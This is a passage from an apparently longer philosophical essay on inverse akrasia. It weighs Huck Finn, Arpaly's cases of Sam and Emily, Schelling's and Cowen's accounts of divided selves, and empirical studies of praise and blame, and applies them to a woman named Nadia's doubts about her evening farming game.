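Most philosophers who write about Huck end their discussion well before the end of the book. Clarke thinks this is why they admire Huck so much.

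In chapters 33 to 43, Jim is locked in a cabin on a plantation, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily let him out. Tom wants an escape like the ones in his adventure novels, so they drag it out for three weeks. They fill the cabin with spiders, snakes and rats, and the rats bite Jim repeatedly. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, and he damages his teeth on it. Huck, who goes along with all this, remarks that nothing could have worked better. Tom then reveals that Miss Watson died two months earlier and freed Jim in her will, which he had known all along. Huck is relieved rather than angry, because he finally understands why a well-brought-up boy like Tom was willing to help free a slave.

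Clarke argues that this undermines Bennett's view of sympathy as a check on bad principles. Huck is fond of Jim but still helps to torture him. Even in chapter 16, Huck's sympathies follow his society's morality. When Jim talks about rescuing his children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them and thinks less of Jim.

Clarke also objects that if Huck had recognised, even unconsciously, that being human is enough to make someone a person, he should have begun to treat other black people better. Huck meets about a dozen other slaves after chapter 16 and shows no particular concern for them. He never doubts that slavery is acceptable. When Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with Tom, who has been shot in the leg, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside", which treats him as an exception. Clarke suggests that by chapter 16 Huck had registered only that Jim deserved somewhat better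 treatment than other slaves got. This explains what Huck did on the river just as well. But on Arpaly's own test he would deserve no praise for acting on that thought, because it isn't what made protecting Jim right.

Clarke considers some replies that Arpaly could make. Perhaps Huck recognised Jim's humanity and then lost sight of it under Tom's influence, or perhaps "white inside" is just a story Huck invents to explain his own behaviour. Clarke grants that Arpaly's reading can be made consistent with the text, but finds it strained. One can also put little weight on the ending, as Holton does in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, on the ground that Twain seems to have stopped taking care over Huck's psychology by then. Arpaly herself wrote in 2015 that her argument didn't depend on getting Twain right.

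That reply is fair for an imaginary boy, whose motives a philosopher can stipulate. We have to infer what moves an actual person, and Clarke's more general point is that two quite different unconscious perceptions can produce the same act. We should therefore be slow to claim that someone who acted against her judgment was responding to good reasons without knowing it.

Clarke's own lesson from the book is that people need to deliberate consciously about right and wrong. He traces Huck's later cruelty to the decision to stop doing so. Abolitionists worked just across the river from Huck's home town, and Huck could have asked them why they thought as they did. Clarke blames him only for never asking whether slavery was wrong, not for failing to see that it was. Huck's deliberation in chapter 16, which led him to resolve to turn Jim in, is a possible objection to Clarke's view, but Huck considered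 only whether his principles left him a loophole. Clarke wants him to ask whether the principles are true. That is a better idea, though Clarke admits it might not have worked.

### Did Huck believe he was doing wrong?

All of this assumes that Huck acted against his judgment, which Holton doubts. He calls the condition that Arpaly attributes to Huck "moral blindsight", after patients who can respond to things in front of them but are apparently unaware of seeing them. Someone with moral blindsight would respond to moral reasons without knowing it.

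Much of Holton's evidence comes from a revised text of this chapter that Twain read aloud on his 1895 lecture tour. In it, as Huck paddles away and hears Jim calling, he says that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". A little later he adds that he just let go and gave up. Holton concludes that by the time Huck meets the slave hunters, he has no judgment about what is best, and that his resolution carries him along until he abandons it. That may be weakness of will in Holton's sense, but it isn't akrasia.

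In the published novel, however, Huck returns to the raft and says he "knowed very well" that he had done wrong. Holton replies that Huck may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what goes against his conscience. In another passage from the tour, Huck complains to his conscience that it would have kept him awake for a week whichever choice he had made. Twain described the chapter as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience", and Holton takes him to mean that conscience only checks our conduct against whatever moral codes we have picked up, including ones that contradict each other. Huck would have felt guilty about betraying Jim too, so he must have had some sense that loyalty to Jim was a moral matter.

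Holton stops short of saying that moral blindsight is impossible. Zoë Johnson King argues that if a person has no idea that she is doing something of a certain kind, she does it accidentally, and so deserves no credit for it. Holton replies that bicycle riders briefly steer the wrong way in order to turn, and that they do this reliably and on purpose, though most of them have no idea that they do it. But the steering the wrong way is over too quickly for riders to notice, whereas Huck has time to notice that he and Jim trust each other, and to wonder why.

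Holton gives two reasons to expect moral blindsight to be rare. People like to think well of themselves, so someone moved by good reasons will usually find them and take the credit. Feelings also tend to bring beliefs with them. It is hard to feel for someone and go on believing that he doesn't matter, just as it is hard to see a thing and not believe it is there. We can resist the belief, as we do with optical illusions, but then we feel torn, as Huck does.

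I find this persuasive as a reading of Twain, but the claim is narrower than it may look. Holton accepts that in plenty of ordinary cases people do the right thing by acting against a mistaken judgment. He doubts only that they often do so with no inkling of the reasons that justify what they do.

Other critics explain Huck's case as moral incapacity instead of akrasia. A person with a moral incapacity can't bring himself to do something because of the kind of person he is. Craig Taylor connected the idea with Huck in 2001, and Matilde Liberti has more recently used it to dispute that Huck is akratic. On Holton's account of her view, Huck's act comes from an underlying moral identity. Holton finds this hard to believe, since it is easy to imagine the encounter going the other way. Huck doesn't seem to believe it either, because he reproaches himself for not having "the spunk of a rabbit",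 which would make little sense if he thought he had no choice.

### The Huck who turns Jim in

*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a Huck who has the same feelings for Jim but musters the willpower to hand him over. Enkrasia is acting as one judges best, the opposite of akrasia. In inverse enkrasia, a person does wrong by following a mistaken considered judgment against her deepest cares. This Huck seems blameworthy. But if praise and blame depend on whether an act expresses the person's real self, and Huck's real self is the part of him that loves Jim, then we couldn't blame him for betraying Jim, because the betrayal doesn't express his real self.

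The paper argues against a family of recent theories that locate the real self in what people care about, whether or not they endorse it. Defenders of these theories can reply that Huck must have cared a little about property, or he would never have turned Jim in. The paper answers with a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. People *accept* a norm when following it serves something they care about, but they are merely *in the grip of* a norm when they follow it from habit or social pressure. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. Similarly, a man with a puritanical upbringing who rudely rejects a gentle romantic advance could be wrong to think that he cares about chastity.

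If the argument works, we can praise Huck for responding to Jim without claiming that Huck's feelings are his real self. That seems good, because claims about who somebody really is are hard to check. Experiments suggest that such claims also depend a good deal on who makes them.

### How people judge such cases

Philosophers often appeal to what "we" think of Huck. Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) tested such judgments in *Huck vs. JoJo*, using a modern character called Tom. They wrote four versions of a story and gave each to a separate group of 83 to 85 people. In every version, Tom is a 25-year-old white man who believes that non-white people are inferior and that he has a duty to humiliate them. In two versions, his parents' generation taught him this on an isolated island in Louisiana. In the other two, he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, and chose racism as an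 adult. Tom sees a black man who has fallen in the street and either spits on him, in keeping with his beliefs, or helps him up despite them. Participants rated Tom's blameworthiness or praiseworthiness from 1 to 7.

| Tom's upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taught equality, chose racism | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Taught racism | 5.40 | 5.40 |

A racist upbringing unsurprisingly lowered the blame for spitting, but it also raised the praise for helping by more than a point. Faraci and Shoemaker think that people are responding to difficulty. Someone told throughout childhood that the duck-rabbit picture shows a duck will find it hard to see the rabbit, and we are impressed if he manages it. Shoemaker reported on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) that in several rounds of this research, moral ignorance never reduced praise in cases like Huck's and sometimes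 increased it.

So ordinary people will praise someone for acting against his conscience, but the study provides less evidence about why. Tom has no friendship with the man he helps, and the story doesn't give his motive, so participants weren't judging whether he acted for the right reasons. The study also didn't include a version in which a man who believes in equality helps because he thinks he should, so we can't tell whether people would praise Tom more or less than that man.

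In *Good Selves, True Selves*, a follow-up with 307 participants, Faraci and Shoemaker also asked how much Tom's act expressed "the person he really is deep down inside". The effect on blame appeared again. The extra praise was smaller, and the Tom whom others had taught racism scored 4.9. Ratings of his true self followed much the same pattern as praise and blame, and statistically they helped explain that pattern.

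George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe ran an experiment about a man called Mark, who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Among liberals, 57% said that only his feelings expressed his true self, compared with about 26% of conservatives. In a reversed version, Mark approved of homosexuality but had negative feelings about same-sex couples, and 38% of liberals and 68% of conservatives gave that answer. Participants tended to identify Mark's true self with whichever side of him they agreed with. A friend who loves farming games will likewise be tempted to think that Nadia's true self is the one that plays.

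### From Jim's freedom to Nadia's evenings

Huck's case shows that a considered judgment can be sincere, come with real guilt, and still be badly wrong. He had never examined the rule he was applying. Nadia may be in the same position when she says her hour is wasted. If she examined that judgment, she might find that it rests only on a norm that evenings should be productive.

But Huck's case doesn't support the idea that pleasure is a good guide to action. Huck took no pleasure in protecting Jim, and felt miserable afterwards. He felt wonderful when he resolved to turn Jim in, and again when he wrote to Miss Watson, so if he had gone by what felt good, he would have betrayed Jim.

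Huck's reluctance to betray Jim, which pulled him away from his judgment, also differs in kind from Nadia's wish to play. Huck had spent weeks with Jim, and his reluctance was some evidence that Jim was a person one couldn't decently betray. Nadia's wish is weaker evidence about whether playing is good for her, because people are drawn to pleasant things whether or not those things are good for them.

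Nadia's case is easier than Huck's in one way. To defend Huck, Arpaly has to credit him with a perception that he doesn't know he has, and Clarke and Holton both have reasonable doubts about that. Nadia knows that she enjoys the game. If her evenings are good for her, she could probably list the reasons herself, and her mistake is to give them too little weight. She can therefore check her judgment by thinking about it, which is what Clarke wishes Huck had done. If she copies Huck instead and just does whatever comes handiest, she may go on playing, but she will still believe the rule against it and may well apply it to the next thing she enjoys.

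## The view that a considered judgment can be the mistake

A reader can admire Huck and still wonder whether he acted rationally. Nomy Arpaly took up that question separately in her 2000 paper "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" and again in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*. Two of her main examples are students planning their own lives. They resemble Nadia more than Huck does because, like her, they are the ones who gain or lose by their judgments.

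### Sam, who thinks he should become a hermit

Suppose Sam, a college student, has concluded that he should become a hermit because he thinks he would get more work done without a social life. He cares about his work, so this is a real reason, but he has left out most of what he knows about himself. He knows that he mopes whenever he spends more than a weekend alone, and that he hardly works when he mopes. If he considered everything he believes and wants, he would see that becoming a hermit is a bad plan, even as a way of getting work done. He never carries out the plan and keeps having dinner with his friends, though he still believes he should become a hermit.

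Arpaly's argument has five steps:

1. A considered judgment is a belief. In Sam's case, it is the belief that becoming a hermit would be best.
2. Like any other belief, it can fit badly with the rest of what a person believes and wants.
3. How rational an act is depends on all of the person's beliefs and desires, including the ones she didn't think of while she was making up her mind.
4. An act can therefore conflict with her considered judgment and still fit the rest of her beliefs and desires much better than the act she judged best.
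5. If those other beliefs and desires are also what move her, she is more rational in acting against her judgment than she would be in following it.

Defenders of considered judgment will want to dispute the third step. They can say that a judgment made "all things considered" already takes account of the person's other beliefs and desires, so it isn't just one more item alongside them. But the phrase describes what the person set out to do, and they may not have done it. Sam, for example, meant to consider everything but thought mostly about his reading list.

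The second step is about fit, and a judgment that fits well can still be false. In the comments under *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post defending Arpaly, a reader objects that if you think option A has a 90% chance of winning, it is rational to choose A, even if B wins. That is true, but Sam's mistake is different because he already has the evidence that solitude would be bad for him and has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

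Hinchman (2012) points out in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia* that Arpaly's conclusion is also only comparative. She doesn't claim that Sam is perfectly rational at dinner. In her book she writes that following the judgment in such cases would make a person "significantly irrational", while acting against it makes her "only trivially so". Sam would do better still to give up the belief. *Rational Akrasia* gives the example of an Uncle Bob whose common sense and basic decency keep him from living by his dopey opinions. His relatives can be glad that he doesn't act on those opinions and still wish he held different ones.

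### Audi, McIntyre and Jones

In 1990, Robert Audi and Alison McIntyre each published a paper questioning whether akrasia is always irrational. Like Arpaly, Audi measures an act against the person's outlook as a whole. McIntyre emphasises that a person can be wrong about what she has most reason to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may overlook a reason, wrongly decide that it isn't one, or give it too little weight. Nadia could have made any of these mistakes. Perhaps she thinks enjoyment is never a reason for an adult to do something, or counts it as a reason but undervalues it.

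McIntyre's early argument leaves a gap, because having most reason to do something isn't the same as being rational in doing it. A man whose brakes are about to fail has most reason to stay at home, but if he has no way of knowing that, he isn't irrational to drive. According to Stroud and Svirsky, McIntyre's 2006 paper corrects this, among other things. Arpaly's version avoids the problem because it relies only on what the person already believes and wants.

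When someone responds to reasons that she left out of her deliberation, it may be partly because she feels them. Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, argues that emotions sometimes alert us to real and important reasons without giving us anything we could put into words. For example, an experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient whose chart looks fine. She may even conclude from the chart that there is nothing to worry about, and still find herself stopping at his door every ten minutes.

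Sam was simply careless, but Jones goes further. She thinks an emotion can be right even when the judgment against it is "internally justified", meaning the person has good grounds for that judgment from her own point of view. The nurse may have read the chart correctly. So even if Nadia has thought hard about her game, she may have missed something that she responds to when she plays.

But Jones claims only that this happens sometimes. She says emotions vary in how well they are integrated with our conscious agency, from not at all to quite substantially. The nurse's unease deserves attention because she has seen hundreds of patients and learned what happened to some of them. A new visitor to the ward might feel just as uneasy because of the smell of disinfectant.

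### Emily, who quits her doctorate

Emily has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. As she goes through the programme, she grows restless, sad and unmotivated. She reconsiders from time to time, but she always discounts these feelings and concludes that she should persevere. Yet she has very good reasons to leave. Her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and she is very different from the people who thrive in the programme. These facts are causing her unhappiness, but she doesn't consider them when she deliberates.

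One day her feelings overwhelm her and she quits on impulse. She still believes she should have stayed, and may well call herself irrational. A few years later, settled in another job, she understands why she was so unhappy. If someone asks why she left, she says her talents lay elsewhere and the programme didn't suit her interests.

For Arpaly, Emily's feelings were right because they came from facts she had noticed, not because they were feelings. Emily reached her judgment that she should stay through deliberation in which she set aside her best evidence about chemistry and herself. If she had stayed, she would have acted consistently with that one belief but against much of the rest of what she believed and wanted.

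Emily's case also helps with the worry that anyone who calls a case inverse is only projecting their own values. Llobera Trias distinguishes third-person inverse akrasia, where only an outside observer thinks the act was better, from first-person inverse akrasia, where the person herself comes to think so. Huck never changes his mind. Emily's case starts as third-person and becomes first-person, which is reassuring because the final judgment rests on her own values. But this isn't conclusive, because people may make peace with whatever they did. If Emily had stayed and become a passable chemist, she might have been just as sure that staying was right.

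### Was Emily just lucky?

One objection is that Emily had no good reason for quitting, since she couldn't give one on the day she quit, and that her impulse was right only by luck. *It just dawned on me that* (2019), a blog post that works through Arpaly's paper, points out that this objection assumes a person can't act for good reasons without knowing it. Arpaly replies with two kinds of everyday case in which people seem to do so.

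The first is fast action. A tennis player in the middle of a rally has no time to deliberate about every shot. She sees her opponent leaning to the left and plays the ball to the right. If we call the shot brilliant, we are crediting her with more than luck. She played it because of her opponent's position, and she acted on that reason without first working through an argument.

Fast action shows that a person can respond to reasons without deliberating, but it isn't much like Emily's case. The tennis player hasn't concluded that she should hit the ball to the left, and she could probably explain the shot afterwards. Emily has years to think, and her thinking goes against what she does.

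Arpaly's second kind of case, which she calls "dawning", is closer. A person changes her mind without deliberating, after long exposure to new evidence. Arpaly describes an alternative Emily who spends three years noticing how badly chemistry suits her, but never brings this up when she considers her future. At the end of the third year it dawns on her that she should quit, and she does. She isn't akratic, because her judgment has changed, and she also seems perfectly rational. Many people have learned in this way that a friendship was over, or that they had come to like a town they used to complain about.

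The two Emilys notice the same facts over the same period, and neither reaches her decision by reasoning about them. The process changes the second Emily's opinion before she acts, but not the first Emily's. If we accept that the second Emily was responding to reasons all along, it would be odd to call the first one lucky. This argument is good, but it would be stronger if we knew more about how such changes of mind happen. *It just dawned on me that* raises the possibility that fast action and dawning both involve an unfamiliar kind of deliberation. That wouldn't help the objection much, since the first Emily could have deliberated in that way too.

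To test whether Emily was right to leave only by luck, we can imagine that chemistry had suited her very well. If she would then have been happy and stayed, her decision to leave depended on chemistry being wrong for her, and it wasn't a coincidence that she was right. But if a dark flat and a long winter had made her sad, and she would have left any programme that February, then she was lucky that this one was wrong for her. Arpaly's argument applies only if Emily's feelings depended on how well chemistry suited her.

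Another of Arpaly's cases, retold in Harman's (2007) *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, passes the same test. A man mixed up with the mob has decided not to call the police, and then finds himself calling them. Without realising it, he has been noticing for some time how wrong his involvement is, and his wish to break away has grown as he noticed. He is surprised by his own call and thinks it is a mistake. He presumably wouldn't have made it if the group had been harmless.

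The luck objection has a harder version. Even if Emily's feelings depended on the misfit, she had no grounds for thinking that they did, so from her own point of view it was still an accident that acting on them worked out. Chicken sexers, a common example in philosophy, can supposedly sort male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Someone doing this for the first time may be reliable, but she has no reason to trust herself until she has seen her results.

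By this standard, the Emily who quits is like the beginner. She would have been in a better position if she had known that acting on this sort of restlessness had worked out well before. I don't think this refutes Arpaly, because Emily would have no better grounds for ignoring her feelings and staying than for acting on them and quitting. It does suggest that a feeling's track record matters, and people can learn something about that record.

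*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), a commentary on Arpaly's book, raises a different doubt by arguing that she confuses responding to reasons without realizing it with holding one's principles in an incomplete and provisional way. The commentary is about moral principles, but a similar doubt applies to Emily. Perhaps she was only ever provisionally committed to the doctorate, and quitting showed what her view had been for some time. If so, the judgment she acted against was much less settled. Arpaly can stipulate that Emily firmly believed she should stay, but when real people state a conclusion, it can be hard to tell whether it is provisional or firm without asking them.

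### The charge of faulty reasoning

Emily's critics can grant that her quitting was no accident and still say that she reasoned badly, because she acted against her own conclusion. Arpaly answers that Emily's reasoning went wrong when she reached that conclusion. If Emily had stayed, she would have avoided acting against it only by acting on a worse mistake. Quitting may make as little sense to Emily as Davidson supposed, but Arpaly denies that this makes it irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that we can "act rationally just when we cannot make any sense of our actions".

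According to the encyclopedia, this is unlikely to persuade the other side. Anyone who thinks a considered judgment has the special role of settling what to do will still find Emily at fault for acting against hers, however many of her other beliefs supported leaving. Arpaly's examples don't show whether judgment has that role, but they make it hard to claim that Emily should have stayed, which few of Arpaly's critics want to claim anyway.

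Hinchman offers a way to keep much of what both sides want. He agrees with the critics that akrasia is never rational, but points out that Emily can get out of it in two directions. She can bring her conduct into line with her judgment, or she can give up the judgment. Whether the second counts as meeting the demands of rationality depends on how we state the demand. There are two versions:

- **Narrow scope:** if you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
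- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

The requirement to intend what we judge we should do has a narrow and a wide version. On the narrow version, once Emily judges that she should stay, rationality requires her to intend to stay, however foolish the judgment. On the wide version, rationality only forbids judging that she should stay while not intending to, so she can satisfy it by intending to stay or by giving up the judgment. The philosopher John Broome favours the wide version because the narrow one, together with the idea that we ought to do what rationality requires, would let a person create an obligation to do something foolish just by judging that she ought to do it.

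Hinchman thinks Arpaly treats Emily's judgment as fixed and so asks only whether she should follow it. If she can also give it up, any argument that following it would be less rational becomes an argument for giving it up. Developing an idea from Jones's paper, Hinchman argues that if Emily keeps deciding to commit herself to chemistry and keeps failing to, her failure may reasonably lead her to mistrust the decision. He insists that the mistrust must be reasonable, and that abandoning a judgment through forgetfulness, confusion or "perverse self-rebellion" isn't reasoning at all.

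This seems the best account of what Emily should have done, but it gives a person in Nadia's position an obvious excuse, since anyone who breaks a resolution can claim that she has begun to mistrust it. Hinchman's proviso rules this out in principle, but in practice it helps if she has some reason to mistrust the judgment besides the unpleasantness of following it, and if she thinks about it when she isn't tempted.

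### An account is not an instruction manual

Although Arpaly holds that a considered judgment can be the mistake, she explicitly doesn't recommend acting against one's judgment, even occasionally. In *Unprincipled Virtue* she distinguishes an account of rationality, which explains what makes people's acts rational or irrational, from an instruction manual for being rational. Her theory is an account. No correct manual could include the instruction to act against your best judgment, because nobody could follow it.

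Harman shows why with an example about two job offers. The reasons she lists clearly favour job A, but she has a strong gut feeling in favour of job B. She remembers the chemistry student and thinks her gut may be responding to something she hasn't listed, so she takes job B. By trusting her gut, she has come to judge that B is the better choice. She has therefore acted on her considered judgment, although she appears to have followed the forbidden instruction.

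Some other instructions have the same defect. *Rational Akrasia* mentions "Don't think of an elephant" and advice to do something for a reason other than the advice itself. Someone may be better off not thinking of an elephant, but telling her so doesn't help.

Arpaly can therefore agree with defenders of considered judgment that her theory doesn't help Emily while she is deciding, but the theory may still be true of Emily. Similarly, a doctor can truthfully say that a patient would sleep better if he stopped trying so hard to sleep, even though the patient can't do much with that information while he is lying awake.

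Harman thinks Arpaly is too modest here and that the theory does yield some advice. According to Harman, people who notice that they are inclined to act against their considered judgment shouldn't automatically conclude that doing so would be irrational, because they may have good reasons they haven't articulated. People can follow this advice by looking again before they decide. Harman thinks it will be good news for "the more neurotic and over-analytical among us".

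She adds some cautions on Arpaly's behalf. Gut feelings are unreliable, and conscious deliberation is more useful for complicated and remote questions, such as how to vote. People should also be suspicious of an instinct that suits a motive they know to be bad. For example, someone who knows she is unhealthily hungry for power should think twice about her inclination to accept a burdensome position as head of department.

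Harman points out that people also misjudge their motives, so that last caution may not count against Nadia's game, even though she would probably say that the motive it suits is laziness. A woman with too little self-esteem may mistake her reasonable desire to have an important job for a hunger for power. Similarly, someone who believes she is lazy will be suspicious every time she wants to rest, including when she is tired.

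### What a friend can say

Emily can't hold her judgment and also reason from the premise that it is false, but a friend can easily think "Emily believes she should stay, and she is wrong." *Rational Akrasia* has the more dramatic example of a new mother who, in a bout of depression or temporary insanity, judges that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it. She can't bring herself to do it. All her friends find it obvious that she loves the child and that it will bring her great joy, and they are relieved that her attachment kept her from acting on her judgment.

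The friend can also say what she thinks. Suppose Emily's friend tells her that she has come home miserable from the lab for two years, that she never talks about chemistry unless someone asks, and that the only days she enjoys are the ones when she teaches. These are facts that Emily has been leaving out. She might respond in several ways:

- She agrees, changes her mind and leaves. She is now acting on her considered judgment, so leaving is no longer akratic.
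- She explains that she is miserable because her father is ill, and that she was very happy in the lab before that. The friend was mistaken, and Emily's judgment is now better supported than it was.
- She can't decide. For the moment she has no considered judgment, so neither staying nor leaving would be akratic.
- She disagrees, but the remarks stay with her and she quits a month later, still thinking that she shouldn't.

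Only the last response leads to inverse akrasia. The friend couldn't have been aiming at it, because she was trying to persuade Emily, and it would make no sense to tell Emily to leave while still believing that she should stay. So an adviser can recognise inverse akrasia, and be glad of it, but can't recommend it. If her advice works as intended, the person takes the better course of action without akrasia.

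So the friend has an ordinary task, which is to give Emily reasons she can examine. The friend doesn't need to tell Emily to trust her feelings or call them her true self. Giving reasons also deals with the problem of luck, because if Emily leaves for those reasons, she will know why she is leaving.

Instead of arguing for leaving, the friend might also say only that Emily always seems to set her own unhappiness aside when she makes decisions, and suggest that she reconsider with that in mind. This gives Emily a reason to mistrust her judgment, in Hinchman's sense, without telling her what to conclude. It is often a better choice for someone who suspects a mistake but doesn't know enough to be sure.

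The friend can't bypass Emily's judgment altogether if she wants to be an adviser. If she secretly threw away Emily's re-enrolment form, Emily might end up in the same better job, but Emily wouldn't have quit intentionally or for any reason of her own.

### Does Nadia's habit qualify?

Nadia's evenings count as inverse akrasia, in the demanding sense in which Emily's quitting does, only if they meet four conditions.

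Nadia seems to play the game intentionally, as akrasia requires, because she has to find her tablet, open the game and water her crops. Stroud and Svirsky give the example of a parent who decides not to turn on the light while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes so violently that an arm flies up and hits the switch. That isn't akratic, because the parent didn't turn on the light intentionally.

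**She plays against a judgment she holds at the time.** This is the most doubtful condition, since Nadia may condemn the game only at eleven o'clock. The simplest way to find out is to ask her what she thinks of it just before she starts. Even if she sees nothing wrong with it then, her harsh opinion at eleven could still be mistaken. An adviser who wants to help Nadia should care more about whether she is wrong than about whether her case counts as inverse akrasia.

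**Playing is better for her than what she judges she should do instead.** Arpaly's argument suggests examining this by asking how well the judgment fits the rest of what Nadia thinks, rather than relying on an adviser's view of how to spend an evening. Suppose she believes that her sister's hour of knitting is a sensible way to unwind, that her colleagues ought to rest more, and that she is kinder to everyone after a quiet evening. Then her judgment that the hour is wasted fits poorly with her other beliefs, much as Sam's judgment that he should become a hermit fits poorly with his. Suppose instead that she has always regretted giving up music, admires people who practise every day, and has noticed that she can hardly remember last month's evenings. In that case her judgment fits very well, and her fondness for the game is what doesn't fit.

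Checking how well Nadia's judgment fits her other opinions is a useful place to start, because she can answer the questions herself without accepting anybody else's values. The results aren't conclusive, though. Her judgment may fit well only because all of her opinions about rest come from the same mistaken source, or it may fit poorly because she has a good reason to treat herself differently from her sister.

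**She plays for the reasons that make playing better.** If the evenings are good for Nadia because they are restful and enjoyable, then rest and enjoyment have to be what draw her to the game. But she may open it because her crops will wither if she doesn't, or because she automatically taps the icon whenever she sits down. She might then get a good rest by accident, like the man whose laziness kept him away from the gym on the night the roof fell in.

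A person can be moved by the right thing in the wrong way. Harman describes two women who each give a spare cookie to Annabelle because it will make her happy. Olivia deserves some praise for this. Trudy is obsessed with Annabelle and would give her the cookie even if doing so hurt other people, and Harman thinks she deserves none. Trudy responds to one good feature of her act and to nothing else that could matter. Nadia would resemble Trudy if she did enjoy the game but would keep playing however much it harmed her.

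Nadia only has to play less when the game stops being restful, and put it down when something more important comes up. She doesn't have to be sensitive to every consideration that makes an evening good, which would be too much to ask of anyone. So an adviser could learn a lot from the evenings when she didn't play. If she skipped the game when a friend was in town, and gave it up for a fortnight when an update made it tedious, then she is probably playing for the rest and enjoyment. If she kept harvesting through that fortnight even though she was bored, she was probably playing only because of the game's pull.

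## The view that neither the judgment nor the habit takes priority

Frankfurt and Watson both looked for the part of a person that has the authority to decide what she does. Some economists and philosophers doubt that a divided person always has such a part. Suppose again that Nadia is content with her game at eight o'clock and condemns it at eleven. On this view, both attitudes are equally hers, and an outsider who backs one of them is siding with one part of her against another.

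### Schelling's two selves

The economist Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, recalls seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition as a boy and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. The boy who made that decision at bedtime was warm, and the boy who woke in the night was too cold to fetch the blanket and resolved to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime the warm boy made the decision again, and he always left the blanket off.

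The warm boy is an exception to the usual view that the person who makes a resolution is farsighted and the person who breaks it is shortsighted, because he found it easy to be brave about a cold he wasn't feeling. Schelling also questions whether a man who resolves to run three miles before breakfast is being farsighted. The man may be thinking of his health in old age, or he may just have forgotten how unpleasant it is to gasp for breath for half an hour.

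Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes this kind of conflict from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure that their hotel room has a television. Schelling is interested in the traveller who expects to want the film and for that reason asks for a room without a television. In the ordinary case, people act as their own referee and make room for each mood. The traveller has no referee and behaves as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what should happen during the other's turn. Schelling mostly insists on the "as if", though he wonders whether there might literally be two selves.

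Suppose a friend asks you to restrain him later, and when the time comes he asks you to let him go. If he is drunk and wants his car keys, it is easy to decide which request to honor. Schelling thinks we usually feel bound to the sober friend who asked for help, because we will have to face him tomorrow. It is also fairly easy to favor a heart patient's diet over his midnight binge. Schelling finds it harder to choose a side when people who starve themselves out of vanity occasionally give up and have a good meal in good company. He remarks that many of us have tried to help someone escape from "a regime of austerity" that seemed ill-founded and stifling.

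Even the easy cases bothered Schelling on reflection. In an old film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them to stop, but afterwards he bears no grudge. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked them. Then he imagined thanking them and learning that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment. He wondered whether he would take back his thanks, for fear that they would do it again.

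Schelling concluded that he couldn't tell whether an hour of extreme pain was worth the life it saved, even if both were his. He compares this to weighing one person's pain against another's pleasure, which most economists think we can't do. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits he is taking sides. He also notices that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". An assistant that hears from Nadia only at eleven o'clock likewise doesn't hear from the self that might disagree.

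Schelling's most serious case is a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and is relieved at midday that nobody listened. Schelling thinks that asking which is the patient's authentic self may be the wrong question, because both can be authentic. A helper then has to be fair to two selves with opposite needs, as he would be to two people.

### When the rule-maker is too strong

In *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, Cowen (1991) argues that most writers on self-control, including Schelling, have concentrated on how to restrain impulses and neglected how to loosen rules. He distinguishes a "rule-oriented" self from an "impulsive" self. He avoids other economists' labels, "rational" and "irrational", because they would favour one self from the start. He sees no reason to presume that the rule-oriented self should win.

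Cowen gives several reasons why people can be too disciplined. One is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The self that makes a rule often isn't the one that has to live under it, as with the boy and his blanket. People may also focus so much on what a rule will achieve that they overlook its drawbacks. Cowen's extreme example is Immanuel Kant, whose servant woke him at five every morning with the call "It is time!" and had orders never to let him sleep longer, however much he pleaded. On his daily walk, Kant took care not to perspire or breathe through his mouth. His biographer thought that this anxious regularity "at last got the mastery over him".

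Cowen also denies that only the rule-oriented self plans ahead. During the Second World War, some Americans who heard radio appeals for war bonds telephoned immediately to commit themselves before their caution could override a generous impulse. Cowen adds that a workaholic may show off his rigid habits to his friends, hoping they will make him take a holiday. Nadia asks for a strict plan, but she also mentions that she enjoys the game. Part of her may hope that someone will object, or she may just be describing the situation.

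Defeating an impulse may also just shift the problem to another part of a person's life. Cowen imagines a person who can't give up chocolate because shopping malls offer so many free samples, and who takes up an excessively strict exercise programme instead. If Nadia objects to unproductive hours in general, she may still object to them after quitting the game, and could next try to give up crosswords.

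Cowen says he relies on argument and anecdote, so we can't learn from his article how common overdiscipline is. He also grants that the rule-oriented self may need to win in cases of alcohol or hard drug abuse. Kant's routine may have harmed him while benefiting his readers.

Cowen credits George Ainslie, the psychologist whose work on approaching rewards was discussed earlier, with recognising that people sometimes need freeing from their own controls. Ainslie's theory of willpower helps explain why. In his view, a personal rule works by turning each choice into a precedent. Without a rule, a smoker is deciding only about one cigarette, which will do her almost no harm. Once she has a rule, she expects that if she smokes this one, she will smoke the next one too. Her whole future as a non-smoker then seems to depend on this choice, which gives her a strong motive to refuse.

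But the same mechanism can make a harmless exception look like a disaster. Ainslie argues that people may keep obeying a rule long after it has stopped helping them, to protect their confidence in their own will, and he regards this as a form of compulsion. Suppose Nadia has adopted her strict plan and is in bed with a fever. An hour of farming would do her no harm, but it would count as a lapse, so she lies there doing nothing.

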